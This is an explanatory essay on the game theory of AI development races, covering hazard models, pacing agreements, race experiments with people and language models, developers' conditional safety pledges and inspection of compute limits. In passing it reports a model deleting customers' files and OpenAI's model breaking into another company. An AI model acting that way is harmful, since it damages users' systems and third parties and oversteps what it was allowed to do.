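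Going slower gives safety research more time to work before each new level of capability, but the developer also spends more months running dangerous models. Gan measures the danger by the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. In his baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 per cent of what it would have been, so delay is usually worthwhile. His "value of a month" is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard over the whole period.

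A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the value of a month is at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of developers, three in the baseline, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 per cent. Each month of delay reduces the value of a developer's reward by *r* because the reward comes later. The rate is multiplied by *N* because a developer that slows down alone lowers only the hazard from its own research, a third of the total. A month of delay must be worth 0.75 per cent to the industry before a developer benefits from waiting alone. Of this, 0.25 comes from discounting, and the other 0.50 arises because each developer's speed also endangers the others.

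The rest of the formula covers commercial leadership. The number κ, 0.075 in the baseline, measures how strongly the market rewards arriving early. A one-month head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year head start multiplies them by 2.5. Each developer has *N* − 1 = 2 rivals for the prize, and Gan assumes that π, the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, is 0.5. This part of the formula comes to 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.075, or 7.5 per cent.

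The hurdle for a racing developer is therefore 0.25 + 0.50 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent a month. A common rule slows all three developers together, so the whole hazard falls and nobody's odds of winning change. The hurdle is then 0.25 per cent a month. So a racing developer will turn down a month of delay even if its benefit is up to 33 times what the industry as a whole would need to accept it.

Gan then calculates how fast developers go and how likely a catastrophe is in each case.

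| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

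None of these figures estimates the real risk of a catastrophe. The numbers in the row for three racing developers are inputs to Gan's model. He took the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters had judged them plausible. He also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. The other rows show what happens in the model when something changes from this starting case.

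The results depend heavily on the risk assumed for racing. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk, the racing hurdle is 1.7 per cent a month and a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 per cent, so there is far less to gain. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent, although for a broader question than his. Below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes developers choose the assumed 50 per cent. The same is true if the period lasts less than about 13 months, because the danger is then concentrated in so few months that hurrying through it becomes more attractive.

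The common rule that cuts the risk to 6 per cent would also be very hard to accept, because it almost stops capability research and makes the period last nearly six years. If governments or companies would tolerate only a year's delay, the risk falls to 47 per cent, not much better than with two developers racing.

The effect of adding developers depends on further assumptions. Gan assumes that each new developer brings its own compute, and that total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, developers may slow down as their number grows, although in Gan's calculations total risk still rises with every developer up to five. He also assumes that developers earn nothing from customers along the way. With four or five developers, they use all their compute for research and safety and none to serve customers, which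 a real company could hardly afford.

If *N* is 1, the formula gives a hurdle of 0.25 per cent, so a monopolist would go as slowly as an industry under a common rule. On safety alone, the model's results therefore support monopoly, the outcome that rivalry is supposed to prevent. The model has no term for what a monopolist might do to everyone else after the dangerous period, so it cannot show whether the extra safety would be worth the loss of rivals.

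### Restraint by one developer, publication and extra safety work

In the simple prisoner's dilemma, a developer that holds back alone gains nothing, but in Gan's model it reduces the risk somewhat. If one of three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve. But the developer that holds back arrives about four years after the others, and by Gan's formula its chance of the prize falls from one in three to about one in eighty. A company's investors seem unlikely to agree to that. Gan also finds that whether rivals slow down in response to a small cut depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of the business.

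Publication does much better in the model. If every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable, nobody can get ahead, so the reward for speed disappears. Each developer's research also moves all of them forward, so each developer weighs the whole effect on hazard against the gain from arriving sooner. Developers then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to.

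Gan presents this as an ideal case. Developers who delay publication have a head start until they publish, and work that they keep private brings the race back. Foreign rivals can read the findings too. Alexander argued against openness in 2015, saying that published work lets the most careless person set the pace. The two disagree because Gan assumes that all developers have the same stake and the same view of the danger. If one of them thinks the danger is imaginary, it will continue at full speed using everyone's discoveries, as Alexander feared.

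A government might also require more safety work without limiting speed. In Gan's model, if every developer has to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5, racing developers put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. With a common rule on speed, the same safety effort lowers it to 4 per cent. If safety research instead becomes a quarter more productive, the risk falls to 66 per cent. It would fall to 63 per cent if developers kept the same pace, but they speed up because a month of delay now removes less danger. Across the cases Gan tried, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of such gains. For this reason he does not expect the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety without limiting speed, to slow the race.

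In the model, developers respond to safety work by hurrying, which offsets part of the safety gain, but everyone is still safer than before. The offset is probably smaller in reality, since a company that moved all its remaining compute into research would lose its customers.

### Rivals who can see each other stop

Developers in these models choose once and cannot react to each other, but *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets them react. The paper starts from an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

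Their model has two firms, which advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more the better its own technology is, and less the better its rival's is. The hazard, or chance of disaster in a given period, depends on the most advanced technology reached so far and ends when both firms have stopped. A firm that expects its rival to stay where it is weighs how fast its profits would rise if it continued against the hazard of continuing. If another month would raise its profits by 2 per cent, it prefers to continue when the chance of disaster that month is 1 per cent, but to stop once that chance has risen to 3 per cent.

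Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where these two rates are equal. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival then has no reason to go on. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that the leading firm always goes at least as far as a monopolist would. A monopolist has less to gain from further progress because it has no rival to take customers from.

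That limit disappears if firms are too slow to notice that a rival has stopped. Both may then race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival noticing in time. The same happens in a simplified version of the model if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. Information about rivals made things worse in the game of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams learned how close the race was but had no way to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such information lets a firm see that its rival has matched its restraint, and mostly makes things better. It does not always help even there, because quick detection can tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first.

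*Racing to Ruin* models only two firms, so it offers little evidence about the effect of adding more, although it argues that the upper limit would hold for any number. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies that effect directly. In its model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes into speed, and the AI that eventually arrives is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Gan gets a similar result in a model where new firms bring their own compute. The agreement between two quite different models makes the conclusion somewhat more believable, but both assume that being first is worth a lot.

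Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms. Each firm expects to gain from someone reaching artificial general intelligence if there are fewer firms than this, but if there are more, they all race towards something they expect to leave them worse off, because a firm that dropped out would still face the danger. Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it makes the result more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. The researchers conclude that mergers, limits on resources and the entry of a cautious public developer can each improve matters in some circumstances. Antitrust authorities normally treat a merger of close rivals as a harm, so a government that took this model seriously would find its safety policy in conflict with its competition policy.

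### People playing the race

All of this is theory, and there is very little evidence about how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each played a technology company against one other participant. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

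Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 than at 60, but the standardised difference was −0.03, which is practically zero. People's general taste for risk also didn't explain their choices, contrary to the researchers' other prediction.

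One reason may be that the experiment rewarded a small amount of danger at every risk level. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe shares the prize and ends with 59 points. Playing Unsafe once wins the race outright and, even at the 90 per cent maximum, brings only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points. Players therefore gained by being slightly less careful than their rivals, and the formal models contain the same incentive.

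The experiment gives at most weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless. The finding in the title came from looking through the data after the experiment. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3. That effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

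The rival's last move was a much better predictor. Among players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002). That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent. Even this is an association, and the rival's move may not have caused the player's choice. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how they would have behaved without one. Unlike an AI catastrophe, which would affect everyone, the setback in the experiment affected only the player who had taken the risk.

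Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, and Google's Gemini models between 73 and 83 per cent. The people in the earlier experiment chose it 56 per cent of the time. Human winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, as one would expect when Unsafe moves are faster.

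The effect of falling behind differed from model to model. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When its instructions described it as willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). In general, a sentence about the company's attitude to risk changed the models' play far more than their position did. Pham and colleagues also tested whether another, smaller model understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but could work out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. They call their findings exploratory, and the results are better evidence of how models respond to instructions than of how a race between companies would go.

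### Competing on safety

Competition could also make developers safer. Customers do not want a product that leaks their data or damages their systems, so a company with a reputation for safety may win business from careless rivals. In September 2026, after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Mark Zuckerberg implied that this was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. If companies delay dangerous models for their own reasons, a common rule would improve safety less.

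Anthropic has long described its strategy as a "race to the top", in which a frontier company adopts good safety practices and others feel pressure to match them. There is some evidence that this happens. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying its safety measures to its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within about eight months. The experiment also offers some support, because players who answered an Unsafe move with another were also more likely to stay Safe when their rival did.

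*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers that share a market in proportion to their speed, but nobody adopts a product if someone finds out that its developer ignored safety. This kind of competition works only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose that a developer facing a safe rival earns 1 by being safe and 2.4 by being unsafe, as in each round of the experiment. If the chance of exposure is *p*, an unsafe developer can expect to earn 2.4(1 − *p*), so a safe developer earns more only if *p* is above 58 per cent.

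In Gan's model, if customers cared half as much about who arrived first (halving κ), three racing developers would cut the share of compute they use for research from 50 to 8 per cent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. Buyers willing to wait for a safer product could therefore reduce the risk more than a developer that slowed down alone, but much less than a common rule could.

Whether customers would wait for a safer model depends on what they can see. They notice when a model deletes their files, and they hear about it when one breaks into another company, as OpenAI's did. They cannot easily tell whether a developer has skipped a test for a danger that has not yet appeared, and they have no say over models the developer uses only for its own research. Even a well-informed customer may choose the faster developer, because the customer gets a better product today and bears only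 a tiny part of the risk the developer creates. Competition on safety therefore does more to prevent frequent, visible failures than to prevent a catastrophe that would happen only once.

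## Keeping an agreement when a rival may cheat

If customers do not reward caution enough, developers could still agree among themselves to slow down. Such an agreement fails in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but real developers choose again with every training run. Each can base its next choice on what the other has done, so a developer that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation later.

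### Repeating the game

As before, each developer gets 3 in a round when both hold back and 1 when both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with this one, allowing for both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. If a developer values next year's profit 5 per cent less than this year's, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the contest will be over by then, its δ is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86.

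Suppose each developer holds back until it sees a breach and then races for ever, a strategy called a grim trigger. Holding back in every round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A cheater gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in all. Holding back is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The threat to race if a rival cheats is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But racing in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the developers are (that is, for any δ), so patience makes an agreement possible without guaranteeing one.

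A developer gains more from cheating the longer it can hide the breach. The detection lag is the time from a breach until rivals notice it and can respond. If the lag is *k* rounds, the cheater gets 5 in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition for keeping the agreement becomes δ^*k* ≥ 0.5. The developer must value a payoff *k* rounds away at least half as much as the same payoff now. This requires a δ of at least 0.79 when *k* = 3 and at least 0.94 when *k* = 12. A developer with a δ of 0.9 will keep the agreement if the lag is six rounds, but not if it is seven.

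The threat also depends on nobody knowing when the game will end. If both developers know that round ten is the last, neither can punish a breach in it, so both race in round ten. Nothing they do in round nine can then change what happens in round ten, so they race in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Developers who expect the contest to finish on a known date face the same problem. Uncertainty about the date helps, but it may not be enough if the contest is likely to end soon. A developer that sees a 40 per cent chance each year of the contest ending has a δ of at most 0.6 a year, so it would cheat if it could hide the breach for much more than 16 months.

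### When cheating can win outright

With these payoffs, a cheater benefits for a few rounds at most. But a developer that gained a decisive advantage would win permanently, and nobody could punish it afterwards.

Take δ = 0.9, so that holding back for ever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Suppose that one round of cheating wins everything, a prize worth *V*, with probability *q*. If the attempt fails, the rival notices and both race from then on, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. The cheater can expect

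5 + *qV* + 9(1 − *q*) = 14 + *q*(*V* − 9).

If *V* is 100, this comes to 14 + 91*q*, and restraint holds only while *q* is below about 0.18. If *V* is 1,000, the limit is 0.016.

Patience helps much less here than in the ordinary repeated game, because a patient developer also puts more value on the future prize. Suppose the winner gets 10 in every later round instead of a lump sum. With δ = 0.9 the limit on *q* is 0.20, and as δ approaches 1 it rises only to (3 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 0.22. Slow detection lowers the limit sharply. If *V* is 100 and cheating goes undetected for three rounds, with the same chance of winning in each, the limit falls from 18 per cent to about 4 per cent a round.

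These calculations assume that nobody can win the prize in an open race. If somebody could, a punished cheater would still have a chance at it, so the threat of punishment would be weaker unless developers feared losing more than they wanted to win.

The threat of later punishment fails when cheating could give a developer a decisive advantage, because rivals could then no longer punish it. An agreement can survive if a cheater is unlikely to win before rivals notice the breach, which is more plausible when AI advances in small steps than when one training run might decide the outcome. Agreements are also easier to keep if winning is worth less, for instance because the developers have promised to share the proceeds.

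### False alarms and forgiveness

Developers will rarely be sure whether a rival has cheated. If the rival's next model is surprisingly good, the rival may have used more compute than the agreement allowed or found a better algorithm.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models the problem of cheating in cartels, groups of companies that agree to produce less so that prices stay high. Companies in the model see only the market price, not one another's output. The price falls when a company produces more than it agreed to, but also when demand is weak.

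The members agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all enter a price war, producing at competitive levels for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. A company that produces more than its share earns more right away but makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds when the extra profit from a small increase in output equals the expected loss from the added risk of a price war.

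Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, yet price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The members know that nobody cheated, but they fight anyway because excusing low prices would make cheating profitable. Green and Porter contrast this with an earlier model by James Friedman, in which a cartel that detects cheating permanently abandons restraint. Without random changes in demand, that threat deters all cheating, so the members never have to carry it out.

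Permanent punishment reduces the value of the agreement when false alarms are possible. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the payoffs are unchanged. Each round in which both developers hold back carries a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and if one cheats, the other catches it 60 per cent of the time. Without false alarms, the agreement would be worth 30 to each developer.

| Response to an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a breach | Value of the agreement |
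|---|---|---|---|
| Race for ever | 5% | 60% | 23.8 |
| Race for three rounds, then hold back again | 5% | 60% | 27.8 |
| Race for ever, but only on strong evidence | 0.5% | 20% | 29.1 |

Forgiving after three rounds yields 4 points more than never forgiving. Forgiving after two would be too soon, because a cheater would gain an extra 2 points and expect to lose only about 1.7 from the punishment.

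The last row shows a limit to the case for forgiveness. *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010) quotes the economist David Pearce, who explains that using a milder punishment and triggering it on weaker evidence is generally less efficient, because weak evidence is poor at telling good behaviour from bad. In the example, developers do best by ignoring most of the suspicious signs and responding very harshly to the few that are hard to explain innocently. If they have only ambiguous signs, the forgiving strategy is better.

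A false alarm about AI could do more harm than the table shows, because three rounds of racing may be enough to cause the catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent. Green and Porter also assume that every member sees the same price. A developer that acts on private intelligence may look like the cheater to a rival that hasn't seen the evidence, and the rival will feel entitled to race too.

### Trust and the speed of news

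In *Racing to Ruin*, the model in which two firms decide when to stop for good, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how fast news must travel. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. With a constant hazard λ, racing for ever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(*r*α).

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *r* is the discount rate. In the paper's example, the hazard λ is 1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and *r* is 0.1, so the limit is 15 units of time. If news travels faster than that, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. The limit is surprisingly long, given that a hazard of 1 means racing firms can expect a disaster after one unit of time on average. The danger is so great that a firm does better by stopping first than by continuing to race,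 even if its rival takes a long time to follow. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit would be 7 units.

Those results assume that each firm knows the other is rational. If each suspects that its rival might never stop, faster news can do harm. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. When the average delay in news is somewhat longer than 2.3 units, both stopping at once and both racing for ever are equilibria. When the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, racing for ever is the only equilibrium, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop at the agreed time. Below 0.6 units, the rival would notice so quickly that stopping first becomes worthwhile.

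A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement that a larger improvement would save. In this example, though, that happens only if each firm thinks there is between about a 7 and 12 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop.

### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

Most proposals ask developers to slow down rather than stop for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so if time is measured in years, one unit of capability is what a firm gains from a year at full speed.

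The safety threshold represents the state of safety research and institutions. It advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm exceeds it, both firms face the same hazard, which may grow as the firm moves further above the threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A pause does not immediately remove the danger, because models already above the threshold stay dangerous until safety catches up.

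Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance equally. *Pacing* means that when both firms are at the threshold, they advance with it at speed *g*. If one firm is ahead, it may slow down or pause while the other catches up. *Racing* means going at full speed forever.

The comparison is easiest when the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. If both firms pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) without risk, and each firm's future is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its current yearly profit. If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard acts like extra discounting, and the future is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

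λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Suppose safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, so *g* = 0.5, and α − β = 0.10. Joint pacing then starts to beat joint racing at a hazard of 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, or 5 per cent a year.

That comparison shows what the firms would prefer to do together. Fudenberg and Koh derive a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, to determine whether one firm would slow down while its rival keeps racing. A firm that slows from full speed to *g* gives up (1 − *g*)α in profit growth. If its rival slows too, it gets (1 − *g*)β back, because the rival's progress then reduces its profits more slowly. If α is 0.25, β is 0.15 and *g* is 0.5, the higher cutoff is 12.5 per cent a year, and the possible outcomes are:

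| Hazard above the threshold | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Yes | No |
| 5% to 12.5% a year | Yes | Yes |
| Above 12.5% a year | No | Yes |

The table's results assume that each firm's strategy depends only on the firms' current capabilities and the state of safety. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

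In the top row, firms race even at a hazard of 4 per cent a year, which adds up to about a one-in-three chance of disaster over ten years. They accept this risk because they count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about what a disaster would do to everyone else.

In the middle row, the firms face a coordination problem. If the hazard is 8 per cent and *r* is 0.15, pacing is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit and racing 7.7 times. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race. An agreement, or even a credible public statement, could help most here, because once each firm expects the other to pace, pacing is in its own interest.

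Because danger pushes firms towards restraint, a safeguard that reduces the danger can lead them to race. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is 6 per cent and both firms are pacing along the threshold, with no risk. If a new safeguard cuts the hazard to 4 per cent, pacing stops being an equilibrium and the firms race, with a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. Faster safety progress does not have this drawback. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs, to 2.5 and 6.25 per cent, because a firm that paces then gives up less growth.

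Fudenberg and Koh also let firms react to all past events, as in the repeated game. As long as the hazard never exceeds the higher cutoff, firms can sustain permanent pacing by threatening to race forever after any departure if and only if each firm values pacing at least as much as racing. This requires no condition like δ ≥ 0.5, because each firm sees the other's capability at once and a cheater gains almost nothing before the punishment starts.

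Firms that can respond to each other's past actions can also reach other agreements, some of them less safe. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under certain conditions, both firms can earn more by taking turns to develop above the threshold than by pacing. The example with a hazard of 8 per cent meets these conditions. The agreement that is best for the firms may therefore be riskier than the one the public would want.

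Pacing also has to start early. If the firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause while safety catches up, losing growth and staying exposed to the hazard. In the same example, two equally capable firms would accept a pause of up to about 2.3 years. If safety needs longer than that to catch up, they race for ever. An outside rival could shorten the acceptable pause, and Gan treats the lead over such a rival as a hard limit on any delay.

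### Hidden capabilities

All this assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is, but AI companies use their systems internally before releasing them. A further version of the mathematical model therefore adds a lag *L* between when a firm develops an AI system and when it deploys it. The rival sees the system only once it is deployed, and the system earns money and creates danger only from then on. A firm can race in secret for the length of the lag. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheater has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps.

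Pacing is impossible below the lower cutoff and possible above the higher one, whatever the lag. Between the two, it is possible only if the lag is no longer than a limit, *L*\*. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the following limits for the example's values of *g*, α, β and *r*.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5.5% a year | 8 months |
| 6% a year | 16 months |
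| 8% a year | 4.5 years |

When pacing is only slightly better than racing, a few months of secrecy can decide whether pacing lasts, but firms can tolerate a lot of secrecy when the danger is greater. A company could therefore gain by letting outsiders see its unreleased models, if this persuades its rival to keep pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company, could shorten the period of secrecy.

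These long tolerable lags probably make agreements look sturdier than they are. In the model, profits rise smoothly with a firm's lead, and no lead lets one firm shut the other down. At a hazard of 6 per cent, a firm that races in secret for 16 months ends up eight months of full-speed progress ahead, which earns it more money but does not end the contest. If a lead of that size gave it even a moderate chance of a decisive advantage, the calculation with *q* and *V* would apply, and the agreement could fail at a much shorter lag. The assumption that a hidden AI model is harmless until release also leaves out some of the danger.

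The model also assumes that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. In reality, nobody can measure it, and a developer that thinks safety research is far ahead will see no reason to slow down when its rival does. The model is most useful for showing that profit-seeking firms might restrain each other without government involvement, provided they see the same serious danger, notice cheating soon enough, and cannot win outright by cheating.

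### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have promised restraint and then changed their promises as competition grew. OpenAI's 2018 charter warned of a race that would leave no time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

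In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this amounts to a promise of low enmity, since a developer that is content for a careful rival to win has little reason to cut safety to beat it. But the promise applied only to rivals with the right values, and the charter left the details to case-by-case agreements. A company in a close race could easily decide that its rival was not careful enough to deserve help.

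OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principles* (2026) reports that the company will no longer step aside in this way. It also quotes a post from the same month in which Altman compared artificial general intelligence to a "ring of power" that makes people "do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. His proposal is closer to the founders' hope that many AIs would check one another than to the charter's idea that one project would finish with help from the rest. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects to keep revising its positions and promises to be open about when, how and why it does so.

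Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment the company made in 2023 not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Under that policy, Anthropic would have to pause if the safeguards were not ready, whatever anyone else was doing. A new version replaced this approach on 24 February 2026, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet.

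Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", the same one shown in the payoff table. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

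The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for AI that can automate AI research. Under the industry-wide recommendations, a developer of such AI should make a strong case that even the best-resourced states will not be able to misuse or steal its models, unless those states are part of a credible safety regime. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal AI development, and published risk reports with outside review. Anthropic says it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally" commit to the recommendations. It has instead made what it calls competitor-contingent commitments, under which it aims to follow the recommendations when it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

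People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions said it might do so if other developers did not keep similar commitments. The post concedes that the old policy gave the impression that Anthropic could not back out later, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that if the promise was conditional, Anthropic could have said so directly, and called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one massive.

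Readers had reason to expect what the commenter describes, but the post is right about how firmly the promise bound the company. In game theory, someone who can revise a promise at will keeps it only while doing so is in their interest. Anthropic would have had the most reason to revise its old pledge when a pause was about to make it lose its place at the frontier, which is also when outsiders would have most wanted the company to keep it.

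Unconditional restraint also gives a rival no incentive to join in, because in the payoff table the rival does better by racing. A conditional pledge can change that, because a rival that races loses the restraint of the developer that made the pledge. In this respect Anthropic's new position is closer to the strategies that sustain cooperation in the models. But in Gan's racing model, restraint by one developer alone achieves about a quarter of the safety gain of a common rule, and a purely conditional pledge gives up that gain until the others move.

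A conditional pledge can work like the strategies in the models only if rivals know what would count as a breach and what would follow. The terms "other relevant AI developers" and "confident" leave a lot of room for judgement, so a company that wants to race can usually find a competitor that has not done enough.

Developers could agree in advance on the conditions for a pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists an agreed pause among the ways AI companies could cooperate. All of them would stop development if certain safety thresholds were breached, so no company would have to decide alone whether to stop first. Without such an agreement, two companies that have each pledged to slow down if the other does may both keep racing, each truthfully saying that the other has not slowed down.

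## Detecting a breach

When two companies have each pledged to slow down if the other does, each needs a way to see what the other is doing. Verification means that outsiders check whether a party is doing what it agreed to do. Its difficulty depends on what the agreement limits, because AI work that fills a building with equipment is easier to detect than work that fits in a few lines of code.

### What an inspector would have to see

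An agreement might limit training compute, the models a company runs internally or how fast its models improve, or it might require a certain amount of safety work before each new step.

Training compute leaves the most physical evidence. A hundred thousand modern AI chips draw roughly 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, and they need cooling equipment, power lines and many deliveries. Models that a company runs only for its own staff are harder to spot, because they use the same chips as models serving customers, in buildings that look the same from outside. Measuring the pace of improvement requires testing the newest models, including unreleased ones. Safety work produces documents and test results, but a company can produce those without doing the work well.

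Better algorithms leave almost no trace. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, a developer can stay within a fixed limit on training compute and still train a model next year that would need three times the limit today. Something like this may already be happening. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace. An inspector who watched only the size of Anthropic's training runs would have missed the change.

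### When inspection deters cheating

Inspection deters a developer from cheating if

*pF* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that the inspector catches a breach, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from cheating. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by training a larger model than the agreement allows, and would lose $500 million in fines, contracts and rivals' cooperation if an inspector caught it. Then *p* must be above 100/500, or 20 per cent. If the penalty were only $50 million, even certain detection would not deter the developer. Like the threat of later punishment, inspection also fails to deter if cheating could bring a decisive advantage.

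Inspections cost money, so the inspector also has to decide whether to inspect. Suppose each inspection costs $10 million and has an 80 per cent chance of finding a breach if there is one, and that catching a breach is worth $250 million to the inspector. No predictable pair of choices is stable, because one side would always gain by changing its choice. If the inspector always inspected, the developer would never cheat, and the inspector would be wasting its money. If the inspector then stopped, the developer would start cheating, and inspections would be worthwhile again.

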